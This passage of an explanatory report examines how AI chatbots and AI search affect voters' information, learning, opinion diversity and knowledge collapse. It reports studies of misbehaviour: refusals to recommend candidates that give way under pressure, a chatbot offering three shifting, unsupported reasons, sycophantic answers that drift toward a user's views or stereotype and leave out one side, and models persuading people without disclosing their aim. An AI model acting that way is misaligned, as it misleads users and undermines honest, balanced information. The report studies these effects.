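Most of the remaining answers were incomplete or unclear. They got the main point right but left out details such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot, which officials count later if the voter proves eligible. In English these answers made up 16% of the total, so hardly any could have been refusals. Incomplete answers also accounted for about 64% of the drop in quality between English and Spanish.

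The models could often supply the missing facts when asked directly, but a voter who had never heard of a rule would not have known to ask about it. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check.

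Arizona shows why agreement among models is a poor guide to what an answer should contain. Voters had five calendar days to fix a problem with their signature for the 2026 election, but five of the six models (83%) gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. With an 80% agreement threshold, the outdated rule could have counted as correct.

These error rates may be higher than the national average, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes in the law or a history of disputes. They also tested most of the models through developer connections, not the public apps. After their test, OpenAI added to ChatGPT voting information compiled with state and local officials, and it promised links to official election sources in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Those links could fill a common gap. In nearly 1,000 answers that the non-profit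 States United collected in late 2025 and early 2026, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website 39.4% of the time and Google's AI 55.6%.

The models handled false claims better. De la Fuente and colleagues included leading questions based on rumours about election fraud, and the models rejected the claim in about 90% of cases in both languages. Vague replies were more common than agreement, particularly from Gemini and Meta's model. Vague replies can also mislead, by making a settled question look open. In an earlier test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld the result.

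Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports that by September 2026 the big chatbots were becoming more willing to discuss the election. But a study of seven AI systems by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found that they still often failed to answer voting questions, especially in Spanish. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 32% of the Spanish questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

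The 32% seems to conflict with the near absence of refusals in June, but it combines refusals with technical failures, so the share of true refusals could be much lower. The second study also covered Google's AI Overviews, which don't appear for every search. In both studies, Spanish speakers got less from the same systems.

The second study also found that 13.9% of a sample of answers from October on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a step or go on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the study used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that its comparison had found similar results on the public website.

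### Refusals that give way

NPR reported these results, along with a test of its own, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR's testers posed as three New York voters (a liberal, a conservative and an independent) and asked five chatbots whom to vote for.

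All five chatbots declined at first. The testers then wrote that they were in a hurry, and within two or three prompts Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had each given the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider. None gave the independent a list, and Gemini refused all three voters. The voting study calls refusals that give way like this "leaky refusals". Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* describes the same behavior in Claude and ChatGPT.

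Whether someone is in a hurry should not affect whether a chatbot recommends candidates. The chatbot's first reply suggested a firm rule, which it then broke without explaining why. People who accepted the refusal had to compare the candidates themselves or look elsewhere, while those who persisted got a shortlist matched to their stated views.

Such requests may be uncommon. OpenAI said the test was designed to provoke a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September. It also described the lists as responses to the criteria in the prompts. The test used only three invented voters in one state, so it shows that the refusals can fail but not how often they do.

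### What an apology tells the reader

Chatbots also back down when a user challenges an answer, and they usually apologise. The philosophy paper *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that these apologies are empty. A serious human apology accepts responsibility and commits the speaker to behaving differently. A chatbot produces the words because people use them in similar situations, and it can't make that commitment.

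In one of their examples, a user asked a chatbot built on Meta's Llama for links to its sources. The chatbot said it couldn't provide any and apologised for the inconvenience. When the user asked why, it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse particular sites, then apologised again. The user objected that this made no sense. The chatbot then withdrew both reasons, said that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links, and apologised a third time. It gave no evidence for any of the three explanations. The last may be true, but it sounded no more certain than the first two.

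In another example, a user opened a conversation with Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot apologised before it knew what the answer had been about, so the apology wasn't evidence that the answer was wrong.

Magnus and colleagues note that an apology could be informative if a chatbot apologised more for serious errors and kept its answer when it had made none. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and the user asks after every answer whether it is sure. Each time the chatbot apologises and changes its answer, it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

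| | Gives way half the time, right or wrong | Gives way on 10% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 10 | 18 |
| Right answers at the end | 50 | 90 |
| Share of apologies that followed a real mistake | 20% | 69% |

The first chatbot ends up no more accurate than a coin toss, and four of its five apologies retract a true statement. The second chatbot's answers improve under pressure. A user who sees only one apology can't tell which kind of chatbot wrote it.

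When a chatbot apologizes and changes its answer, the variety of information can shrink because the second answer replaces the first, whereas a list of search results keeps both of two pages that disagree. The chatbot then treats its earlier position as a mistake, even if specialists defend both positions. Someone who challenges the claim that nuclear power is safe may get an apology and a list of dangers, when a better reply would have explained what the two answers disagree about.

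A changed answer can still be useful. A reader who gets two conflicting replies has seen two positions, and may start to doubt the chatbot's confident answers. If the correction includes a link to an official page, the reader can check the correction there instead of relying on the apology.

### Would the reader have found it anyway?

Search engines leave things out too. They rank some pages so low that few people see them, and remove others for legal reasons. Since 2014, people in Europe have been able to ask Google to remove certain results from searches for their name. The Oversight Board notes that search companies have also had to decide whether to comply with legal requests that make critical political speech harder to find.

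When Google removes or buries a page, the effect is more like a silent omission than a refusal, because the results look complete without it. An open refusal is more honest in this respect. But removing one page usually leaves others on the same subject, whereas a chatbot's refusal can withhold the whole subject, as Bard did with Putin.

Whether refusals make narrowing worse depends on what people do next. The audits show that chatbots refuse some questions, that these refusals cluster around certain governments and languages, and that a search engine sometimes had the missing information. They don't show whether people gave up after a refusal, because the researchers sent the questions themselves rather than observing users. A refusal could even widen what someone reads by sending them to a page of links they would have ignored if the chatbot had answered.

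The size of any loss also depends on how often chatbots refuse. At the 3.3% rate that Noels and colleagues found, 1,000 people asking about politicians would get 33 refusals. At DeepSeek's rate on sensitive Chinese topics, 1,000 people would get about 360. If half of those refused looked no further, about 17 people would go without an answer in the first case and 180 in the second.

Trying another chatbot after a refusal works best when systems differ. The user whom Claude Sonnet 4 refused in March 2026 could have got the same flyer from Grok 4 Fast. But companies also build these models into products such as customer-service tools and office assistants, whose users may not know which model wrote the refusal or that another would have answered.

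## How do AI answers change what people read, learn and believe?

Learning what people do with chatbot answers requires studies of real readers, because audits only cover what chatbots write or refuse to write. Readers of one newspaper saw a wider range of topics when AI answers appeared above its search results. On Google, AI Overviews led people to open fewer websites. In other experiments, people asked more one-sided questions of a chatbot than of a search engine, and learned less deeply from the chatbot's summaries. These findings are compatible, because the researchers set different tasks and measured different things.

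### A newspaper adds AI answers to its search

*The Washington Post* ran a randomised experiment on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before it launched its AI search tool. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the records of 37,561 readers. Of these, 26,639 saw the usual ranked list of articles when they searched. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

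The researchers used a program to sort the archive into 58 topics and estimate how much of each article belonged to each topic. They counted an article when a reader opened it, and an AI answer when it appeared on the screen. They estimated an answer's topics by averaging the topic shares of the articles it cited. They defined "shared information" as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary-search group.

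| | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader, where one whole article or answer counts as 1 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Readers who saw an article or answer mainly about a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Average share of a reader's information on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |

Shared information rose by 69%. The effective number, the same measure that Wright and colleagues used for claims, rose by about one topic per reader. (The last two rows cover only readers who saw at least two articles or answers.)

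The amount of information per reader rose by 82%, so readers could have more in common and also see a wider range of topics. Shared topics grew more slowly than the rest, so their share of what readers saw fell from 50% to 46%.

The topics people read about also became more alike, with the average similarity between two readers rising from 0.026 to 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this rise came from people who would otherwise have read nothing after searching, because the researchers scored any pair that included someone with no measured reading as 0. Such people made up about 40% of the ordinary-search group but 11% of the AI group.

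On this website, at least, AI answers didn't stop readers from looking further. About 21% of searches ended the visit, with or without AI answers. With AI answers, the share of searches that led straight to another search rose from 10% to 22%. Readers opened 19% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 5% more articles overall.

### Is an answer on the screen worth an article?

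The 69% figure depends on counting an answer shown on screen the same as an article someone chose to open. Displayed answers account for 98% of the increase in shared information. By the researchers' count, an answer was about 120 words long and an article about 1,200.

When Lee and colleagues counted each answer as half an article, the increase in shared information was about 35%. If an answer counts as a tenth of an article, in line with its length, the increase is about 8%. A tenth may be too low because a summary fits more information into each word, but the experiment didn't test what readers took in. Time on search pages rose from 105 to 167 seconds per reader, which suggests that people read the answers, although they spent some of that time looking at the links.

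The gain in variety for individual readers disappears when only the articles they opened are counted. The effective number of topics was then 4.58 with ordinary search and 4.61 with AI answers, which was not a statistically significant difference. People did open articles on slightly less popular topics with AI answers, and the share of the ten most popular topics fell to 38.1%.

The size of the gain also varies greatly with how researchers measure topics. It was 0.97 topics per reader with one version of the topic program and 0.32 with a second. When the program used the wording of the answers instead of the articles they cited, the gain was 4.22. All three measurements showed a gain, but "about one extra topic" is only a rough estimate.

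Covering more topics doesn't necessarily mean including more viewpoints. An answer about nuclear power could draw on articles about electricity prices, uranium mining and weapons without quoting a single critic. Every article came from the same newspaper, so the experiment can't show whether AI answers widen or narrow people's choice of publishers.

The two groups differed slightly before their first search, but the differences explained less than 1% of the variation in who got AI answers, and adjusting for them barely changed the results.

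### Do people still open the sources?

Google users open fewer pages when an AI summary appears. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | No AI summary | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 15% of visits | 8% of visits |
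| Clicked a source cited in the summary | Not applicable | 1% of visits |
| Ended their browsing session | 16% of visits | 26% of visits |

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because they appeared more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", and many of those questions have short answers. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that the differences remained after they controlled for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, but they caution that observational data can't prove cause and effect.

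Pew's click rates are also probably too low. Pew repeated the searches in April to see what Google had shown, so it would have missed clicks on any link that had since dropped off the page. It also recorded only the first three sources in each summary. Both problems affect the exact percentages more than the difference between pages with and without a summary.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, provide stronger evidence because they chose at random who saw AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension hid AI Overviews from 374 people and moved the ordinary results up. Another 396 saw Google as normal. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

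The researchers compared searches for which Google produced an Overview, whether or not the person saw it. People clicked on outside websites 0.61 times per search when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 times when they could see it, a fall of 38%. (Agarwal and Sen later revised the fall to 39.8%.) On searches that produced no Overview, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference.

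When Google's AI Overview was hidden, 46 out of 100 searches led to an outside website, compared with 28 when it was shown. So most of the time the Overview made no difference to whether someone left Google, because they would have stayed anyway or still clicked. Most of the 18 lost visits would have gone to the sites at the top of the results. When the Overview appeared lower on the page, it had no measurable effect.

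Readers may be satisfied without clicking a link, or may click one and be disappointed by the page, according to *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026). But in Agarwal and Sen's survey, people who saw Overviews were no more satisfied with their searches than those who didn't, and found information no more easily.

Unlike the newspaper's readers, Google users didn't search more often when they saw AI answers, so nothing made up for the lost visits. People who search a newspaper's archive have usually come to read the news, and every link leads to more of it, but many people use Google to answer one question and then leave.

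### One-sided questions

Leung and Urminsky found that people already tend to search in line with what they believe. Chatbots could make this worse by encouraging people to write full sentences, which leave more room for opinions than a few keywords do.

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this with 115 Americans. Each person researched one disputed topic, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay about it. The researchers randomly gave each person a list of links, a chatbot built on a 2023 version of GPT-4, or the same chatbot with references. All three tools used the same 47 documents on each topic, with roughly equal numbers for and against.

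The researchers labelled every query as supporting the person's existing view, opposing it or neither. They then subtracted the share of opposing queries from the share of supporting ones.

| | List of links | Chatbot | Chatbot with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of queries, in percentage points | 1.5 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| One-sidedness of the essay, in percentage points | 35.4 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
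| How much more people agreed with an article on their own side than with one on the other, in points on a five-point scale | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

The difference in queries is medium to large by psychology's usual standards. Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread within them, was 0.76 for the plain chatbot and 0.60 for the one with references. But people asked only about 3.5 questions each, so a score of 15 points is about half a question per person.

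The essays were equally one-sided in all three groups, so the chatbot's balanced replies seem to have offset the slanted questions. People's opinions on the topic also hardly changed. Yet afterwards, chatbot users more strongly preferred an article they agreed with to one they didn't. This could affect what they read next, though the study didn't follow them further.

People who used the list of links also favoured their own side when choosing which articles to open, averaging 4.5 that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. Chatbot users did not make this choice because the chatbot combined the documents for them. Counting queries alone therefore overstates how even-handed the people with links were.

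In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that secretly took their side. Their questions became much more one-sided, scoring 42.9 points compared with 15.6 for people who used a neutral chatbot. A chatbot that took the opposite side lowered the score only slightly, to 12.3. It also seemed to make people's essays more balanced, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

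### Learning from a summary

People may learn less from an AI answer than from a set of web pages, even when both contain the same facts, because they put in less effort. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) tested this idea in seven experiments with 10,462 participants.

In the first study, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for someone else, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. The ChatGPT users spent less time on what they found. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more similar across people.

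A separate group of 1,501 people judged advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. According to the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), participants rated advice written after ChatGPT searches as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

The difference persisted when both groups saw the same facts, so worse information from ChatGPT can't fully explain it. It also persisted when the AI summary came with web links. Melumad and Yun attribute the result to the form of the answer. In their account, people given a list of links have to find several sources, compare them and put together their own account, whereas people given a summary don't have to do that work. Shah and Bender had already made much the same argument for "friction" in search.

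*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment that also suggests chatbots can feel more helpful than they are. Undergraduates who used ChatGPT felt more engaged but did worse on a test than those who studied in traditional ways.

These findings apply best to people who want to understand a subject or learn how to do something. The gardening advice came from paid participants who had little reason to care about its quality, and people about to work on their own gardens might read more carefully. The extra work also helps only people who can manage it. In the clinical-trial study that Shah and Bender describe, people with low health literacy did better with a conversational program than with a search engine.

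### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people were trying to do, how much of the old search page they kept and what the researchers counted.

| Study | Task | What happened to the links | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Find news in one newspaper's archive | They stayed, below the AI answer. | Topics on the screen and in opened articles |
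| Agarwal and Sen | Everyday Google searches | They stayed, usually below the AI answer. | Clicks |
| Sharma and colleagues | Research a disputed policy | The chatbot replaced them, with or without references. | The slant of questions and essays |
| Melumad and Yun | Learn something well enough to advise others | ChatGPT replaced them in the basic design. | The depth of the advice |

One reader could experience all four effects. Suppose someone who dislikes nuclear power searches for it in a newspaper's archive. The AI answer draws on articles about electricity prices, waste and a new reactor, so the reader sees three topics when they might have opened an article about one. The summary seems like enough, so they don't open any of the articles. They then ask, "Why does the government ignore the risks?", which is more loaded than the keywords they would have typed into a search box. A week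 later they remember that waste is a problem, but can't explain why engineers disagree about it.

This reader's information has become more varied by Lee and colleagues' measure, but the reader has opened fewer sources, asked a narrower question and learned less than they might have from the articles. The newspaper's results are therefore good evidence that AI answers can broaden the subjects people come across, but weaker evidence about disputed questions, where readers need to see and understand the arguments on both sides.

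Page layout probably matters as much as the AI. The newspaper's readers opened a cited article after 14% of searches, while Pew recorded clicks on cited sources in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. The gap isn't a clean test of design, because the two studies counted clicks differently and the readers had different aims, but it does show that low use of citations isn't inevitable.

### Trust in the answer

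People are less likely to look further if they trust what they have just read. In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that Overviews displaced more clicks among older people and among those who felt comfortable with AI tools.

Citations can increase trust even when nobody checks them. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to find information and make plans. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to open them. When people did check a fact, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used, so they were unlikely to find a view those sources left out.

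Twenty people are too few to show how common this is, but Aral and colleagues report a similar result from a much larger experiment. Reference links significantly increased people's trust in AI search results, even when the links were wrong or the model had invented them. Citations meant to help readers question an answer may therefore make them less likely to question it.

How certain an AI system appears also affects people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), about 200 people judged factual claims with the help of an AI system and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The system's apparent certainty affected their ratings more than whether its advice was correct. Confidence averaged about 5.9 when the system showed high certainty and 5.6 when it showed low certainty, while the correctness of the advice made a difference of about 0.1 points.

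The study supports the claim that a confident answer makes a question look more settled, but the effect was small. It tested claims that were either accurate or inaccurate, so it doesn't show how people respond when a chatbot sounds certain about a matter of values.

### Changing people's minds

A chatbot that argues for a position can change opinions more than a written message can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than a fixed message written by AI, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) more. These figures imply that a conversation shifted opinions by about 10 points in total and a message by about 7. The conversations lasted nine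 minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid.

AI persuasion can also affect behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies that tested whether models could get people to sign real British petitions without disclosing that purpose. The comparison group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

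In both cases the researchers told the models to persuade, so the results show what a company or campaign could do with a chatbot, not what happens when someone asks an ordinary question. Leung and Urminsky's experiment with slanted queries is a better guide to ordinary questions. In that experiment, ChatGPT's answers moved different people's opinions in different directions. A chatbot that argued for the same position with everyone would instead make their opinions more alike.

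Whether it is harmful for opinion to become less varied depends on what people believed before. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The study measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and compared the change with that in a randomly chosen control group. When fewer people believe a false story, opinion becomes less varied but more accurate. An equally persuasive chatbot would do harm if it were wrong, or if it argued for one side of a question on which well-informed people disagree.

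## Does everyone end up with the same information?

Chatbots make what their users read more alike in some ways and more varied in others. Models from different companies often give similar answers to the same request, so switching chatbots may change little. But many models also lean towards whatever a user seems to believe, so two people who ask about the same subject can get different accounts. AI answers also depend on people continuing to write new material, which may matter more than either effect over the years.

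### Do different chatbots have the same ideas?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and reported on 25 of the models in detail. The requests came from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Yu and colleagues also used. Users wanted, for example, a metaphor about time, a motto for a self-help page and a description of some iPhone cases. Each model answered every request 50 times.

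The researchers used embeddings to score pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 meaning identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, built by rival companies in China and the United States, both wrote the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two other models produced the same motto word for word, though both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family.

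Random pairs of answers to different requests scored lower, between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs don't share a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected. They picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

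| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| Same request and same model, whatever the ideas | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same style. This doesn't explain all of it, because the pairs in the last row score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

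The time metaphors were repetitive, and 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since ancient Greece, and neither team measured how often people make it today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers. They also found that answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried.

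Another measure from Jiang and colleagues suggests that the models are related but not interchangeable. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

Answers to open-ended requests are weak evidence about politics and about factual questions, where readers often need identical answers. The 100 requests came from a wider collection that was 58% creative writing, though some requests asked for explanations or analysis. Embeddings are also a poor measure of disagreement, so two chatbots' answers might look alike whether they take opposite sides on compulsory voting or give the same fair summary of three positions.

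The study shows that chatbots from different companies can produce similar ideas, so a second chatbot may be a poor check on the first. Chatbots that search the web may differ more, because they often draw on different pages.

### When a chatbot agrees with its user

If chatbots agreed with everybody, people with different opinions would get different answers. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five early chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. The ratio ranged from 1.6 to 6.2 across the chatbots.

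Some of that agreement could arise because a chatbot takes the same position whoever the user is. Of the 333 opinions, 199 favoured the cause and 134 opposed it, so a chatbot that always backed the four causes would have agreed 1.5 times as often as it disagreed. Agreeing with a user can also be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore labels whether each user's claim is valid, so that a grader can separate fair agreement from agreement with a claim the chatbot should have corrected.

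A newer experiment avoids part of this problem by varying only what the prompt includes about the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 13 models comment on 450 invented news events, each with evidence for both left-wing and right-wing positions. Some prompts also included the user's opinion, a description of the user's political group, or both. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

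Models differed greatly in which information about the user changed their replies. Llama 3.3's replies shifted by 10.3 points, about half the scale, between users who stated left-wing and right-wing opinions, but by only 4.6 points in response to group descriptions. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, shifted by 15.8 points in response to group descriptions but leaned slightly away from stated opinions. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's reply still moved 6.9 points to the right, so that user would have received an answer suited to a stereotype of the group.

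Replies also became less complete. The scoring models flagged 9% of replies as leaving out one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user. The share rose to 20% with a group description, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both. Users who got an incomplete reply would have had no sign that anything was missing.

The instructions may have encouraged the models to tailor their answers. They asked for an opinion, and those that described a political group said the analysis was for a user with that background. Human ratings of 100 replies agreed only moderately with the scoring models' ratings. The experiment covered only American politics and included none of the leading chatbots of late 2026. It supports the claim that models can tailor political answers, but the shifts may differ in size in ordinary conversations.

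### Answers that use personal data

A chatbot can also learn about its users even if they don't describe themselves. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes a feature that lets AI Mode draw on a person's Gmail and Google Photos. People have to opt in, and can disconnect the apps later. The feature began as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States, and in May 2026 Google extended it to nearly 200 countries and territories without requiring a subscription.

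Google's examples are mostly about shopping and travel. AI Mode might suggest a windproof coat because it has found a flight to Chicago in March, or an ice-cream parlour because someone's photos include many ice-cream selfies. None of the examples involves a disputed question. But an inbox could contain a campaign group's newsletter or a payslip from a power company, which could reveal as much about a person as the group descriptions that Fu and colleagues used.

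Personal data doesn't have to narrow what people read, because a system that knew which arguments someone had already seen could show them a new one. The Google employee who wrote the announcement says the feature found things they would never have considered, but the example is a product, a pair of trainers, rather than an argument.

### Uniform, split or both

Suppose half of a town supports nuclear power and half opposes it. Everyone asks a chatbot how engineers store nuclear waste and whether the country should build more reactors. The table shows three possible outcomes.

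| Town | "How do engineers store nuclear waste?" | "Should we build more reactors?" |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Everyone reads the same account. | Everyone reads the same cautious "yes". |
| Split | Supporters read about strong containers, and opponents read about leaks. | Supporters read "yes", and opponents read "no". |
| Both | Everyone reads the same account. | Supporters read "yes", and opponents read "no". |

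The split town is more varied than the uniform one if we count all the answers in circulation. But nobody in the split town reads the other side's case, and neighbours don't even get the same description of the waste. Residents of the third town start with the same facts, which makes argument easier, but they also share any mistake or omission in the account of storage.

Even a chatbot that agrees with its users can reduce the variety of their reasons. The town's opponents of nuclear power may hold their view for many different reasons, such as cost, accidents or weapons. If the chatbot gives all of them the same standard case against reactors, the town will still have both sides of the dispute but will lose most of those reasons.

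### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson, a political scientist at the University of Poitiers, argues in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) that a society may gradually lose sight of uncommon ideas even if AI makes no factual errors. The Decoder's *To avoid AI-driven "knowledge collapse", humans must actively preserve specialized expertise* gives one of his examples. If someone asks what causes inflation and a model replies "monetary policy", the answer isn't invented, but it leaves out other schools of economic thought.

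Peterson's mathematical model represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve. Common ideas lie in the middle, and rare or specialised ones lie in the two tails. Two online reprints of parts of the paper, *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge* and *The Danger of AI-Generated Information*, explain how the simulation works:

1. People decide whether and how to learn. Traditional methods give them a random sample from the whole curve. AI gives them a cheaper sample that never includes the tails.
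2. They choose whichever option offers them the better personal return.
3. Whatever they learn also becomes public knowledge, which the model estimates from the 100 most recent samples.
4. After 100 rounds, Peterson compares the curve of public knowledge with the true one.

Suppose AI can supply only ideas within one standard deviation of the middle of a bell curve. If nobody uses AI, about 32 of 100 sampled ideas come from outside that range. If half the samples come from AI, the number falls to about 16, and if they all do, to zero. People who then look at public knowledge see little sign of ideas outside the range, so they have less reason to search for them, and the next generation starts from this narrower picture.

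In Peterson's default simulation, public knowledge converges to the truth when AI samples have no discount. Making them 20% cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than they are without the discount. This figure measures the distance between two curves, so it doesn't mean that people hold 2.3 times as many false beliefs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI never supplies a rare idea. Real AI models can list many uncommon answers when people ask for them, and those that can search can find obscure pages. The paper's model also assumes that people choose between AI and other methods, but some use both. AI answers at *The Washington Post* didn't stop readers from opening articles, although Google users opened fewer pages.

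The simulation keeps only the latest 100 samples, while real societies have libraries and archives. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Peterson is interested in which ideas people know about and consider worth pursuing, and a report on waste storage that nobody has opened for 30 years has little influence on either.

Other assumptions may make the prediction too mild. Getting a chatbot answer in ten seconds instead of reading for an afternoon saves far more than 20%. *Understanding Knowledge Collapse and Its Relation to Historical and Current Knowledge*, another reprinted part of the paper, says that wider tails make the collapse worse mainly when AI costs less than 70% of the full price. Subjects with many unusual but valuable ideas could then lose the most.

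But in the model, rare opinions count as part of the truth. If most rare opinions about a subject are wrong, like the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, losing them would bring public beliefs closer to the truth.

### When AI text becomes a source

Peterson also warns about AI systems that learn from other AI systems' output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using several different models would help. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model. In each later round, they retrained the models on text the whole group had generated.

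The researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had more text to learn from. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round slowed the decline, but the number of models made a bigger difference.

These models were thousands of times smaller than those behind popular chatbots, and each began with different text. Companies that train on much the same web pages may get less protection from one another. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also caution that research on model collapse uses eight definitions, some of which conflict. They conclude that several widely publicised scenarios rely on unrealistic conditions and that developers can readily avoid these scenarios.

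Filtering out AI-written pages would not solve the whole problem. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article in their own words. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, but the list of films came from the model. Journalists could already copy ideas from Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

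### Fewer reasons to write

Knowledge could also shrink because people stop adding to it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who put effort into learning gain knowledge of their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge.

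Before chatbots, a programmer with a puzzling error message might have posted a question on a public forum, tried the replies and reported what worked. That fixed their own program and helped the next person with the same error. If an AI agent fixes the program, the programmer is at least as well off, but nobody else learns from the fix.

The model also contains a feedback loop. General knowledge makes personal effort more productive, so as general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from making an effort and contribute even less. If effort falls sharply enough in response to AI, and AI advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. People still get excellent personal advice, but they may be worse off than with a less accurate AI. Better ways of pooling what people learn make it less likely that general knowledge disappears.

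*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but points out that Acemoglu and colleagues' result depends on how far people reduce their effort, which they don't measure. Their model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend, according to the paper.

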